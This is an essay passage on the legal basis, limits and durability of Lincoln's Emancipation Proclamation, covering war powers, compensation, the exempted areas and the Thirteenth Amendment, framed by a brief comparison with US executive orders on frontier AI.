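# Can a Wartime Proclamation Bind the Future? The Emancipation Proclamation and US Executive Orders on AI Safety

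## Proclamations, executive orders and what it means for one to last

President Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation (the Proclamation) on 1 January 1863, in the second year of the American Civil War. He declared free all people held as slaves in the parts of the country then in rebellion. He claimed the power to do this as commander in chief of the armed forces and called it a war measure. Lawyers and politicians were already disputing that power in pamphlets, as the Clements Library's *By Virtue of the Power in Me Vested* documents, and nobody could be sure how much of the Proclamation would stand after the war. The doubt ended in December 1865, when enough states had ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution (the Amendment), which abolished slavery throughout the country except as a punishment for crime.

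A President can act alone and in a day. Whether the act still has any effect years later depends on the legal authority behind it, whom it covers, how easily someone can withdraw it and whether later law takes it over. The same factors decide the fate of recent presidential orders on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Presidents have issued such orders because they regard these models as both a strategic asset and a new means of attacking computer systems, which is how the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the thinking behind President Trump's order of June 2026. Trump's administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq (2026).

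### Two kinds of document

An executive order is a written directive from the President, mainly to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. Courts and Congress still accept the power. George Washington issued one of the first when he asked the heads of his departments for an account of their affairs. Later Presidents have used orders for matters ranging from customer service in federal agencies to the camps that held Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

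A proclamation is a public declaration by the President. Many proclamations are ceremonial, but the UC Davis School of Law notes that some have important legal effects, such as putting a trade agreement into force. In 1957 a committee of the House of Representatives tried to distinguish proclamations from executive orders by their audience. It said that Presidents direct executive orders at officials, while proclamations mostly affect private people. The committee warned that a President has no power over private citizens beyond what the Constitution or a statute grants, so a proclamation without such a grant is "at best hortatory", meaning that it urges people but does not bind them.

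Whether a directive is called a proclamation or an executive order makes very little legal difference. Government lawyers said in 2000 that a directive's effect depends on its substance, not its title. President Trump later restricted travel from certain countries by two executive orders and then by a proclamation, and the Supreme Court reviewed the proclamation without remarking on the change. The main exception is when a statute names the instrument the President must use, as the immigration statute does when it allows him to suspend the entry of foreigners "by proclamation".

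*The Emancipation Proclamation* would have been hard for the 1957 committee to classify. It declared private people free, which is a claim about their legal status. It also committed the army and navy to recognizing and maintaining that freedom, which is in effect an instruction to officials. And it advised the freed people to avoid violence except in self-defence and to work for reasonable wages, which bound nobody. On 14 January 1863 the Navy Department sent the text down its chain of command as General Order No. 4, so naval officers received it like any other military order.

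### Where the legal force comes from

A presidential directive has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated to him. President Truman relied on his constitutional position as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. Congress usually delegates in advance, by statute, but it can also approve an order after the fact. When President Harding set aside a petroleum reserve in Alaska in 1923, it was unclear whether the statute he used allowed him to include land under water. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that the question no longer mattered, because Congress had accepted the reserve's boundaries when it made Alaska a state. So a presidential act of doubtful legality can become legally secure if someone with the authority later adopts it.

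The usual method for testing a President's claim to power comes from a dispute about steel. In 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, agreed with the result but wrote separately, and later courts have leaned on his opinion more than on the majority's. Presidential powers, he wrote, "are not fixed but fluctuate", depending on what Congress has done. He sorted the cases into three categories:

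1. The President acts with the authorization of Congress, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can delegate. Example: in April 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to turn on events more than on legal theory. Example: by 1910 Presidents had set aside public land in at least 252 orders without a statute behind them, and in 1915 the Supreme Court upheld the practice because Congress had known of it and let it continue.
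3. The President acts against the will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and he wins only if the matter is his alone to decide. Example: the steel seizure, since Congress had already laid down by statute how the government could take over private plants and Truman used none of those methods.

A President can win even in the third category, though not often. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their place of birth on their passports, because only the President has the power to recognize foreign sovereigns. Jackson admitted that his grouping was over-simplified, and the Court has since described a spectrum from clear permission to clear prohibition.

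Jackson wrote 89 years after the Proclamation, so nobody in 1863 argued in his terms. His terms are still useful here because Congress had already legislated on slavery. In July 1862 it passed a Confiscation Act that freed the slaves of people who took part in the rebellion, once those slaves came under Union control. Lincoln quoted that act in *Preliminary Emancipation Proclamation, September 22, 1862* and ordered the army and navy to enforce it. In the final Proclamation he did not mention the act and relied on his authority as commander in chief, so it is debatable how much support he had from Congress.

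### Three questions about lasting

"Durably bind" is a vague phrase, and it covers at least three different things that a presidential act might do.

An executive order does not lapse when the President who issued it leaves office. It stays in force until a court strikes it down or someone with the power to do so changes it. But if the President's authority came from an emergency, that authority can end with the emergency. In 1976 Congress passed a law ending, as of September 1978, the powers that Presidents and officials still held under old declarations of national emergency. Lincoln wrote in September 1863 that the Proclamation had no legal justification "except as a military measure", which raises the question of what would support it in peacetime.

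A new President who opposes an executive order can normally cancel it by signing another one, without asking Congress or the courts, unless Congress has written its terms into a statute. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

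Orders mostly reach people outside the government through officials, and the effect can be slight or very severe. Truman addressed his steel order to one cabinet secretary, yet it would have turned the mills' workers into federal employees. Whether an order binds private people therefore depends less on whom the President addressed than on who has to behave differently and what happens to them if they refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Proclamations* adds that courts must take notice of orders and proclamations that Presidents have published under a valid claim of authority. For the Emancipation Proclamation, that was a lot to hope for. Slaveholders behind Confederate lines had no intention of obeying Lincoln, and after the war freed people would need judges and sheriffs to treat their freedom as real.

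An act can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. President Kennedy's 1962 order on how officials should draft executive orders has survived every President since, with only small amendments, such as replacing the word "typewritten". But it imposes no duties on anyone outside the government, and Presidents have ignored it without legal consequence. The camps order of 1942 was nearly the opposite. It had enormous force over private people, but its only justification was the war.

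### Slavery in the states before the war

Lincoln needed a war power because almost no one thought the federal government could free slaves in a slave state in peacetime. The historian James Oakes calls this agreement the "federal consensus". It followed from the Constitution, which gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Schmitt (2022), in *Slavery and the History of Congress's Enumerated Powers*, finds that virtually all Americans of the time thought the listed powers too narrow to justify any regulation of slavery inside a state.

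Even radical opponents of slavery accepted this. House Divided's *Recognizing the Federal Consensus* (2011) collects some of the evidence, including the 1833 founding declaration of the American Anti-Slavery Society. The society's members wanted slavery abolished immediately but conceded that Congress had no right to interfere with it in the slave states. The Republican platform of 1860 defended each state's right to control its own "domestic institutions", which included slavery. Lincoln said in his inaugural address of March 1861 that he had "no lawful right" and no inclination to interfere with slavery where it existed. Oakes grants that there were dissenters, but they were outside the mainstream of both parties.

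The consensus left the federal government some power to act against slavery. Congress governed the western territories and the District of Columbia directly, and Republicans held that the legal right to own a person ended at the borders of the states that recognized it. On that view, the federal government could surround slavery and keep it from spreading without interfering with it in any state, as The New York Review of Books explains in its account of Oakes's work. Congress acted accordingly in 1862, abolishing slavery in the District in April and prohibiting it in the territories in June.

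The other remaining route was a constitutional amendment, and in March 1861 Congress tried to close it. Two days before Lincoln took office, it sent the states an amendment, proposed by Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio, that would have barred any future amendment giving Congress power over slavery within a state. Too few states ratified it. If enough had, it would have become the Thirteenth Amendment, as the National Archives' *On Exhibit* (2015) points out. Less than four years later, Congress approved the actual Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

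War gave Lincoln a different legal basis for emancipation. As long as he confined it to places in rebellion, he could present it as a commander in chief's effort to weaken the enemy, which on its face differs from making property law for a state. He still believed that a general proclamation would be unconstitutional and that only an amendment could end slavery everywhere.

### From the preliminary proclamation to the Amendment

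Lincoln told his cabinet on 22 July 1862 that he intended to free the slaves in the rebel states, and agreed to wait for a military success. Union troops turned back a Confederate invasion of Maryland at Antietam on 17 September. Five days later Lincoln issued the preliminary proclamation as a warning. Most of the dates below come from the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Chronology of Emancipation during the Civil War*; the House vote and the last ratifications come from the National Constitution Center's *On this day the United States formally outlaws slavery*.

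| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 1862 | Lincoln issues the preliminary proclamation: slaves in any area still in rebellion on 1 January will be free |
| 1 January 1863 | Lincoln issues the Proclamation, leaving out Tennessee, southern Louisiana and parts of Virginia |
| 8 December 1863 | Lincoln offers pardons to Confederates who swear loyalty and accept emancipation |
| 16 March 1864 | Pro-Union voters in Arkansas ratify a state constitution that abolishes slavery |
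| 8 April 1864 | The Senate approves the Amendment |
| 15 June 1864 | The House of Representatives fails to approve it |
| 5 September 1864 | Pro-Union voters in Louisiana ratify a constitution that abolishes slavery |
| 1 November 1864 | Maryland's new constitution, which abolishes slavery, takes effect |
| 8 November 1864 | Lincoln wins re-election |
| 11 January 1865 | A Missouri convention abolishes slavery |
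| 31 January 1865 | The House approves the Amendment, 119 to 56, and it goes to the states |
| 22 February 1865 | Tennessee abolishes slavery by amending its constitution |
| 9 April 1865 | General Robert E. Lee surrenders the main Confederate army in Virginia |
| 14 April 1865 | An assassin shoots Lincoln; Vice President Andrew Johnson succeeds him |
| 6 December 1865 | Georgia becomes the 27th of 36 states to ratify the Amendment, which completes the three-fourths needed |
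| 18 December 1865 | Secretary of State William Seward certifies that the Amendment is part of the Constitution |

Five of these entries record states abolishing slavery by their own law. This was the only method that everyone before the war agreed was lawful, and it applied in places the Proclamation did not cover, such as Maryland, Missouri and Tennessee.

Eighteen states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment in the first month or so, but ratification stalled after Lincoln's death. Johnson restarted it by requiring any state that wanted readmission to the Union to outlaw slavery first. South Carolina, Alabama, North Carolina and Georgia supplied the last four votes within a month of one another. Seward's *Announcement of the Ratification of the Thirteenth Amendment* lists 27 states, eight of which had belonged to the Confederacy. Without those eight, the Amendment would have fallen well short.

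Nearly eight months passed between Lee's surrender and Georgia's vote. During that time, the Proclamation was the only legal basis for the freedom of many people in the South. The army it was meant to help defeat had surrendered, its author was dead, and his successor was a Tennessee Democrat who had owned slaves.

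## Whether a war power could free people permanently

The Supreme Court never ruled on whether Lincoln had the power to free those people. He and his defenders reasoned roughly as follows:

1. In wartime the Constitution gives the commander in chief the powers that the law of war allows. The law of war was then mostly custom and scholarly writing about what one side in a war may do to the other.
2. The law of war allows an army to take enemy property.
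3. Slaves were property under the laws of the rebel states.
4. Freeing them would weaken the enemy.
5. Therefore the President could free them.

This conclusion seems to give Lincoln less than he needed. Most of the people he declared free lived in places his army had not yet reached, and he meant them to stay free after the war. The lawyer James Dueholm examined both problems in *A Bill of Lading Delivers the Goods* (2010), published in the *Journal of the Abraham Lincoln Association*. He thinks Lincoln had the power to free them permanently, and that the Thirteenth Amendment's success has discouraged historians from asking whether he did.

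### Lincoln's change of view

In 1861 Lincoln himself denied that a war power could free people permanently. On 30 August General John C. Frémont, who commanded Union forces in the West, declared free the slaves of rebels in much of Missouri without consulting Lincoln. Lincoln asked him to withdraw the order and revoked it when he refused. Lincoln was afraid of losing Kentucky, but he also had a legal objection, which he explained in a letter to his friend Orville Browning on 22 September. He wrote that a general who needed slaves could seize and use them, but that only lawmakers could settle their future once the need had passed. He asked whether a country in which a general or a president could make "permanent rules of property by proclamation" still had a government of constitution and laws.

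In May 1862 General David Hunter declared all the slaves in Georgia, Florida and South Carolina free. Lincoln revoked the order ten days later, but he was less categorical than before about whether a commander in chief could free the slaves of a state. He wrote that he reserved that question to himself.

Lincoln had an answer by 22 July 1862, the date of his first draft, which Dickinson College's *Lincoln as Commander-in-Chief and the Law of War* prints beside the final Proclamation. In the draft he relied on the new Confiscation Act to warn rebels that they would forfeit their property, and on his position as commander in chief to free the slaves. The final Proclamation kept only the second basis. *The Proclamation of Freedom*, an article from the time reprinted by Teaching American History, noted that Lincoln now rested the measure on "purely military grounds". Dueholm thinks he did this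 on purpose, so that judges would read the document as a commander's edict and not as an attempt to make or enforce a law. Lincoln also declared the slaves "free" in the operative sentence, where the preliminary proclamation in September had said "forever free". Dueholm takes the missing word as a sign that Lincoln was unsure how far his power went.

Lincoln later explained his reasoning in three letters. In August 1863 he wrote to James Conkling, for a public meeting in Springfield, Illinois, that the Constitution gives its commander in chief "the law of war, in time of war". If slaves were property, he asked, had anyone ever doubted that an army could take property when it needed to? A week later he refused a request from Salmon Chase, his Treasury Secretary, to extend the Proclamation to the exempted parts of Virginia and Louisiana. Without a military need there, he wrote, he would be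 acting only because he thought it expedient and right, and would be "in the boundless field of absolutism". In April 1864 he told Albert Hodges, a Kentucky newspaper editor, that he had always hated slavery but that the presidency gave him no right to act on that feeling. His oath did oblige him to preserve the Constitution, and so "measures, otherwise unconstitutional, might become lawful, by becoming indispensable" to preserving it. He compared this to amputating a limb to save a life.

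The Conkling and Hodges letters give slightly different justifications. In the Conkling letter, Lincoln argues that the President has powers under the law of war whenever there is a war, and that emancipation is one use of them. In the Hodges letter, he concedes that the measure would normally be unconstitutional and relies on the emergency to make it lawful. The Hodges argument is the riskier basis for a permanent measure, because emergencies end. Dueholm accepts both arguments and treats the oath as adding to the President's powers under the law of war. Later scholars have worried about where the Hodges argument leads. The historian Arthur Schlesinger called Lincoln a "despot", and the political scientists Edward Corwin and Clinton Rossiter wrote of a "dictatorship". Yoo, in *Lincoln at War* (2013), grants that Lincoln claimed he could draw on power beyond the Constitution to save the nation,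 but rejects the charge of dictatorship. He argues that Lincoln believed the Constitution itself gave him enough authority to deal with secession and civil war, and points out that an opposition party kept contesting elections throughout the war.

### The President's share of the war power

Under the Constitution, Congress declares war, raises armies and makes rules about captures, while the President commands the armed forces. The Federal Lawyer's *Abraham Lincoln and the Development of the "War Powers" of the Presidency* (2007) traces this division to the framers' reluctance to trust one person with such large decisions. The framers did not say what a commander may do to civilians and their property.

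Benjamin Curtis, a former Supreme Court justice, took a narrow view of the war power. He had dissented in the Dred Scott case of 1857, in which the Court denied that black Americans could be citizens. His 1862 pamphlet *Executive Power* attacked both the preliminary proclamation and an order of the same week extending martial law. Curtis accepted that a commander may do whatever is necessary and permitted by the law of war, but only to people and property "within the sphere of his actual operations in the field". Joel Parker, a Harvard law professor, agreed that the army could take slaves who came into its lines, but denied that the President could free anyone beyond them.

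The first replies concerned where the war power applied. In *The Power of the Commander-in-Chief to Declare Martial Law, and Decree Emancipation* (1862), an anonymous answer to Curtis, Libertas argued that the field of operations in this war was the whole country. Libertas called it absurd that a commander could take the enemy's grain but not free the men who grew it. Yoo likewise says that Lincoln regarded the entire South as the field of battle. Dueholm points to the conduct of the generals. William Sherman marched through Georgia precisely because the war had not yet touched it, and he stripped farms there regardless of who owned them.

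The best legal authority on Lincoln's side came two months after the Proclamation. In April 1861 he had ordered a blockade of Southern ports without waiting for Congress. The navy captured ships that tried to pass, and their owners went to court. In *Preciat et al v. United States (The Prize Cases)*, named for the term for ships captured in war, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the navy could treat the property of anyone living in a rebel state as enemy property, whatever the owner's loyalties. The majority also held that a civil war is a war without any formal declaration, and that the President must decide how much force it requires.

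Fabrikant (2022) thinks the decision settles the question. In a review of Noah Feldman's *The Broken Constitution* (2021), which argues that Lincoln broke the Constitution by issuing the Proclamation, Fabrikant replies that if the Union could blockade the Confederacy, "surely" it could free the Confederacy's slaves. The decision does seem to defeat Parker's claim that the President had no war powers in a case like this. It also answers the complaint that Lincoln made no exception for loyal slaveholders. But the justices were dealing with ships that the navy had already captured, so the case leaves open whether a President can change someone's legal status without capturing anyone.

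Curtis's second objection, which the prominent lawyer Richard Henry Dana shared, was that a President cannot make law by decree. Curtis argued that a military commander has power to act, but becomes a legislator when he lays down rules for the future. Libertas thought Lincoln was only giving notice of what he would do, as any commander might before entering a city. Dueholm gives a better answer, arguing that a law keeps applying to new cases, whereas the Proclamation took effect once, on the people held as slaves in the places Lincoln named.

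By 1864 Lincoln had almost reversed the position in his 1861 letter to Browning, and he now held that the President could free slaves in the states but Congress could not. Congress had passed a bill for rebuilding the Southern states that would have abolished slavery in them, and he refused to sign it, partly because he doubted that Congress had this power. When Senator Zachariah Chandler protested that the bill went no further than Lincoln had gone himself, Lincoln replied that in an emergency he might do things on military grounds that Congress could not constitutionally do. William Whiting, who became solicitor of the War Department and was the Proclamation's most thorough legal defender, disagreed with him about Congress. Whiting's *The War Powers of the President, and the Legislative Powers of Congress* (1862) argues that both branches have the power in wartime.

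### Slaves as enemy property

The usual authority for taking enemy property is *Brown v. United States*, an 1814 case about British goods that were in the United States when the War of 1812 began. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that war gives the sovereign "full right" to take the enemy's persons and property wherever it finds them. Whiting, Dueholm and Fabrikant all quote this passage.

The case helps Lincoln less than the quotation does. Marshall's Court held that the government could not confiscate those goods because Congress had passed no act allowing it. Whiting quotes a passage from the legal writer James Kent that makes this clear, but he argues that the government needs an act of Congress only for property its army has not captured. It owns captured property at once, without a statute or a judge. By that distinction, slaves on a plantation deep in Alabama look like uncaptured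 property.

Congress had passed a Confiscation Act in 1862, and some scholars think Lincoln would have done better to rely on it. In *Lincoln, The Emancipation Proclamation and Executive Power*, Chambers (2013) asks how much of the Proclamation would have been lawful if Lincoln had no commander-in-chief power and was only carrying out the laws. He finds strong legal support for freeing the slaves of disloyal owners, because the 1862 act required a warning to rebels, the preliminary proclamation gave one, and the act declared rebels' slaves free once they came under Union control. The case is weaker for slaves who escaped from loyal owners to Union lines, and weaker still for slaves of loyal owners who did not escape. The Confiscation Acts distinguished between loyal and disloyal owners, but Lincoln made no such distinction within the areas he listed. He needed the war power for the part of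 the Proclamation that went further than Congress had.

Lincoln called slaves property only grudgingly, telling Conkling that this was the most anyone could say, "if so much". Doing so let him use the slaveholders' premise against them. General Benjamin Butler had done the same in May 1861, when a Confederate officer came to Fort Monroe in Virginia to reclaim escaped slaves under the Constitution's fugitive slave clause. Butler refused, saying that Virginia claimed to be a foreign country and that the men were contraband of war, meaning goods useful to the enemy that an army may seize.

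In *An Act of Justice* (2007), Burrus Carnahan would prefer a nobler basis for the Proclamation. He cites Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century authority on the law of nations, who called delivering an oppressed people a "noble fruit of victory", and suggests that Lincoln was treating the slaves as such a people. Dueholm replies that this confuses a motive with a power. The Chase letter supports Dueholm. If a President could free people because they were oppressed, Lincoln would have had no reason to leave out southern Louisiana or Maryland.

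Whiting didn't think the argument needed the word "property". The government could regard slaves as the enemy's labour force, as loyal subjects forced to help the rebels, or as men liable for military service. In each case a commander had a reason to remove them from their masters. This seems right, so the Proclamation could stand even if the third premise is false. Calling slaves property also raised the awkward questions of whether owners should be paid and whether slaves should be returned to them, which the alternatives avoided.

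### Military necessity

Slaves were clearly useful to the Confederacy because they grew its food and built its defences, which released white men to fight. Simon Cameron, Lincoln's first Secretary of War, asked why the Union should blockade the enemy's supplies and then hand back the men who produced them. In the Hodges letter, Lincoln counted a gain of about 130,000 soldiers, sailors and labourers. By Dueholm's figures, some 190,000 black soldiers and sailors had joined Union forces by the end of the war.

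The legal dispute was over who decides what is necessary. Curtis would have allowed a commander only what he honestly judged his particular operation "absolutely" required. Libertas replied that Lincoln met this test because he had honestly judged emancipation necessary. Whiting cited *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Supreme Court held that the President alone judges whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Given that ruling and the Prize Cases, it seems unlikely that a court would have overruled Lincoln's judgment while the fighting lasted.

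But the same test limited him. He had told Chase that he could not free slaves where there was no military need, so he could not free anyone new once the war was over. His supporters said so too, partly to reassure people who feared a dictator. *War Power of the President*, a wartime pamphlet on his side, stated that these powers exist during the war "and at no other time". Whiting agreed, but claimed that an emancipation the President carried out during the war was "binding forever". What someone does with a power can stand after the power expires, as a President's pardons do after he leaves office. The hardest question was whether the law of war worked that way for captured property.

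### What earlier wars had shown

Defenders of the Proclamation looked for other commanders who had freed an enemy's slaves, and found most of them on the British side. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to rebels' slaves who would fight for the king. In 1779 Sir Henry Clinton, the British commander in America, promised protection to slaves who deserted rebel masters. Admiral Alexander Cochrane made a similar offer in 1814, with a choice between joining the British forces and settling in a British colony.

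The Revolution and the War of 1812 both ended in treaties that forbade the British to carry slaves away, but the British took many anyway. American claims for compensation after the Revolution failed. After the War of 1812, the two governments asked the Russian emperor to arbitrate. He decided that Britain owed an indemnity, and Britain settled in 1826 for $1,204,960. According to Whiting, the emperor relied only on the broken treaty and left open whether the law of nations allowed a commander to free enemy slaves. The owners got money, and the people who had left kept their freedom. That was about as good a precedent for permanence as Lincoln could have hoped for.

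This argument had two weaknesses. First, the United States had spent years arguing the opposite. In 1820 John Quincy Adams, then Secretary of State, told the American negotiator to deny that freeing an enemy's slaves was a lawful act of war. Adams later told Congress that he had written those instructions against his own judgment, and by 1842 he was arguing that a commander could free every slave in an invaded territory. Slaveholders' lawyers could still have cited the official position against the government. Second, Dueholm concedes that the commanders in Whiting's examples had used proclamations to attract slaves to their lines, and that the slaves became free by getting there.

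Whiting's French example is closer to what Lincoln did. In August 1793 two French commissioners in the colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, were facing a Spanish invasion and expecting a British one. They declared all the slaves free under martial law, and much of the black population came over to the French side. The National Convention in Paris confirmed the decree in February 1794 and extended it to the other French colonies. Less than a decade later Napoleon re-established slavery in most of those colonies and sent an army to Saint-Domingue to restore it there too, but the former slaves defeated him. Whiting tells the story to show that France recognized the right to free slaves by military decree. It also shows that a later ruler could undo such a decree even after the legislature had confirmed it, and that emancipation survived in Saint-Domingue because an army of freed people defended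 it.

His South American example is weaker. He quotes Adams's claim that military commanders had abolished slavery in Colombia and that the abolition still held, but slavery lasted there until the early 1850s.

The American army had also freed people on a small scale. During the war against the Seminole in Florida in the 1830s, General Thomas Jesup promised freedom to fugitive slaves who would serve as guides and spies, and two administrations approved. General Zachary Taylor refused to let claimants inspect the black prisoners in his camp, saying he had only prisoners of war. In both cases, officers kept freed people from their owners after the military need had passed, but the army was already holding those people.

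### Payment to the owners

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Slaves were the South's largest form of wealth. Cramer (2019), in *Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation and the Failure to Comply with the Fifth Amendment*, puts their value in 1860 at $3.1 billion, out of about $6.3 billion for all Southern property. Agricultural land was worth $2.3 billion.

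Congress had sometimes acted as if it owed owners payment for freeing their slaves. In 1862 it paid owners in the District of Columbia $300 for each slave it freed, and it later offered payment to loyal owners whose slaves enlisted, but it paid owners in the territories nothing. Lincoln promised in the preliminary proclamation to recommend compensation for loyal owners, but he left this out of the final one.

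Whiting answered that the Fifth Amendment protects peaceful citizens. If it protected rebels in arms, he wrote, the President would have to turn his army into lawyers and serve summonses on the enemy. He argued that the law of war presumed the property of loyal people in rebel territory to be hostile too. He compared these owners to a loyal man forced into the rebel ranks, whom the army could lawfully shoot at. He considered any payment to them an act of grace. He also recalled that in 1814 General Andrew Jackson had put slaves to work on the defences of New Orleans over their owners' protests. British fire killed many of the slaves, and Congress never paid the owners.

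The Supreme Court of Texas objected to this reasoning in *Hall v. Keese* (1868), which Cramer quotes. If Texans had remained American citizens during the war, the court said, the government could not deprive them of property without due process. If they had belonged to a separate state, the Constitution left it to Congress, not the commander in chief, to make rules about what the army captured from them. Fabrikant would take the second option. He says the Confederate states gave up their constitutional rights by seceding, so Lincoln could not have violated the Constitution by freeing their slaves. But the Union's case for the war was that no state could secede. Cramer tries to combine the two positions. He cites *Texas v. White* (1869), in which the US Supreme Court held that Texas had never left the Union, and reads it as meaning that rebel states still lacked constitutional protection while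 they were in revolt.

The Prize Cases offer a cleaner way out. In the Court's view, people in the rebel states could be both enemies and citizens, so the government could use the methods of war against them without conceding that they had left the Union. Dueholm also notes that Curtis and Parker accepted that the army could, without paying anyone, free slaves who reached its lines. An owner lost just as much either way, so Curtis and Parker's objection could not really have been about payment. The Fourteenth Amendment ended the argument over payment in 1868 by forbidding the United States or any state to pay for the loss or emancipation of a slave.

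### The return of captured property

An army may take and use a farmer's horse, but it normally returns it when peace comes. Roman law applied this to slaves through postliminy, the principle that people and things captured by an enemy recovered their old legal status once they returned to their own country's control. Feldman relies on Vattel's account of that rule. Lincoln had accepted something like it in the Browning letter, writing that a general could use slaves but not determine their permanent condition.

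One reply, from Fabrikant, is that the rule no longer applied in 1863. He says Vattel was describing Roman practice, in which owners kept their claim because slaves were easy to recognize and trace, whereas Southern owners had lost theirs through the disruption of war, federal statutes, the Proclamation and finally the Amendment. This is partly circular, because it relies on the Proclamation to show that the Proclamation could extinguish an owner's rights. The Amendment can't show that the rule had lapsed by 1863, because it came later.

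Fabrikant has better evidence in a note to the 1866 edition of Henry Wheaton's *Elements of International Law*. According to the note, most jurists no longer accepted the Roman rule for slaves, and a slave whom a conqueror had freed was "fixed in freedom by the peace". Fabrikant credits Wheaton, who had died in 1848. Dana, a wartime critic of the Proclamation, edited the 1866 edition and almost certainly wrote the note. This need not contradict his earlier denial that a President could make law by decree, since the note concerns people whom an army had actually freed.

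The Union's own rules supported the same conclusion. In April 1863 the army issued, with Lincoln's approval, a code of conduct drafted by Francis Lieber, a professor at Columbia. Article 42 cited the old Roman and European practice that a slave who escaped to another country became free. Article 43 applied this to war, stating that a slave who was captured by American forces, or who fled to them, was "immediately entitled to the rights and privileges of a freeman". Sending such a person back would mean enslaving a free person. Fabrikant treats the Lieber Code as the best available statement of the law of war at the time. But it was written for the Union, four months after the Union had committed itself to emancipation, so a neutral judge might have wanted other evidence as well.

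Dueholm argues that the rule requires an army to return captured property because, by the end of a war, the army has got all the military value it can from it. Slaves were different because they could understand a promise, and the Proclamation weakened the Confederacy only if they decided to stop working for it or to join the Union army. Nobody would have left for freedom that lasted only until the end of the war, because they would have been helping to win a victory that sent them back to slavery. Lincoln had made the same point to Conkling, writing that black people, like others, "act upon motives" and that "the promise being made, must be kept".

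This explains well why the freedom had to be permanent for the measure to work, but it is less clear that it makes permanence lawful. A commander might also win over useful people by promising them the enemy's farms forever, and few lawyers would say that his need for their help was enough to give them title. Dueholm answers that the law of war allows whatever serves a military purpose and isn't inhumane. Lincoln told Conkling something similar, but the principle is very broad, and commanders in other societies have used it to justify worse things.

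Whiting has a narrower argument that seems stronger. He distinguished freeing the slaves then living from abolishing the laws that allowed slavery. If the government took every horse in Massachusetts, the owners would lose their horses, but the state's property law would not change. So Lincoln could free people without making the "permanent rules of property" that he had worried about in 1861. This fits Lincoln's later claim that a valid proclamation could no more be retracted than the dead could be brought back to life. But under this argument, the slave laws themselves survived.

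### People beyond the army's reach

All the authorities for permanent freedom concern people whom an army had captured, sheltered or freed by conquest. Lincoln also declared free a great many people in none of these groups. Carnahan, who defends him, admits that Lincoln "tried to do what no other military commander ever had", because he was taking enemy property that he did not control. Whiting had written as if declaring emancipation were the ordinary way to deprive an enemy of slaves, but his examples don't support this.

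Dueholm accepts that there was no precedent for this but adds that there was none against it. He argues that if the Union had invented a device that made Confederate warhorses balk in battle or bolt to the Union side, the law of war would have let it use the device without capturing the horses first. He also compares the Proclamation to a blockade, which works by discouraging trade with the enemy and does not require the navy to seize every ship.

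The comparison with a blockade is a good one, but it may help him less than he thinks. The Supreme Court noted in the Prize Cases that neutral traders could challenge whether a blockade existed in fact, and no one in those cases disputed that Lincoln's did. A President who announced a blockade and sent no ships would have bound nobody. By the same reasoning, Lincoln could announce freedom across the whole Confederacy in January 1863, but it would take legal effect only as Union soldiers came near enough to enforce it.

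## Where the Proclamation applied and when it took effect

Lincoln's legal argument required a military need, so he named places in rebellion and left out most of the areas that Union troops already held. He named ten states and covered eight of them completely. In Louisiana he left out New Orleans and twelve other parishes (counties). In Virginia he left out the 48 counties that were about to become West Virginia and seven others, including Norfolk. He wrote that these parts were, for the present, left "precisely as if this proclamation were not issued". He did not mention Tennessee or the four slave states that had stayed in the Union.

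The 1860 census gives the number of slaves in each place:

| Place | Position under the Proclamation | Slaves in 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Covered | 462,198 |
| Mississippi | Covered | 436,631 |
| Alabama | Covered | 435,080 |
| South Carolina | Covered | 402,406 |
| North Carolina | Covered | 331,059 |
| Texas | Covered | 182,566 |
| Arkansas | Covered | 111,115 |
| Florida | Covered | 61,745 |
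| Virginia | Covered, except 55 counties | 490,865 |
| Louisiana | Covered, except 13 parishes | 331,726 |
| Tennessee | Left out | 275,719 |
| Kentucky | Left out | 225,483 |
| Missouri | Left out | 114,931 |
| Maryland | Left out | 87,189 |
| Delaware | Left out | 1,798 |

The historian Eric Foner estimated that Lincoln left out about 750,000 people, according to HuffPost's *America's Understanding of Emancipation Proclamation On Its 150th Anniversary Too Simple*, while Prairie View A&M University gives 800,000 in its history of emancipation in Texas. The census supports the higher figure. Tennessee and the four loyal states had 705,120 slaves between them. New Orleans and its parish had another 14,489, according to the Buhler Family's *1860 Orleans Parish Census*, and the parish of St. Mary had 13,057, according to RootsWeb's *St. Mary Parish Louisiana 1860 slaveholders and 1870 African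 Americans*. These add up to 732,666, without the other eleven exempt parishes and 55 Virginia counties. On either estimate, Lincoln declared more than 3 million people free, about four-fifths of the country's slaves.

Some people in the exempted areas celebrated anyway. The Clements Library's *This first day of January* reproduces a diary entry by Isaac Handy, a pro-Confederate minister in Norfolk, who watched black residents march through the city with banners and sashes on 1 January 1863. Observers estimated the crowd at 3,000 to 15,000. Handy thought the marchers had misunderstood Lincoln, and he was right that the Proclamation did not legally apply to Norfolk.

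### How people became free

The Proclamation freed people on the day Lincoln signed it, contrary to a common belief, because he had not exempted all the territory that his army held. The document dealer Seth Kaller quotes Foner's list of places where the effect was immediate: the occupied parts of Arkansas, Florida, North Carolina and Mississippi, and the Sea Islands off South Carolina. Foner estimates that it freed 50,000 to 70,000 people there.

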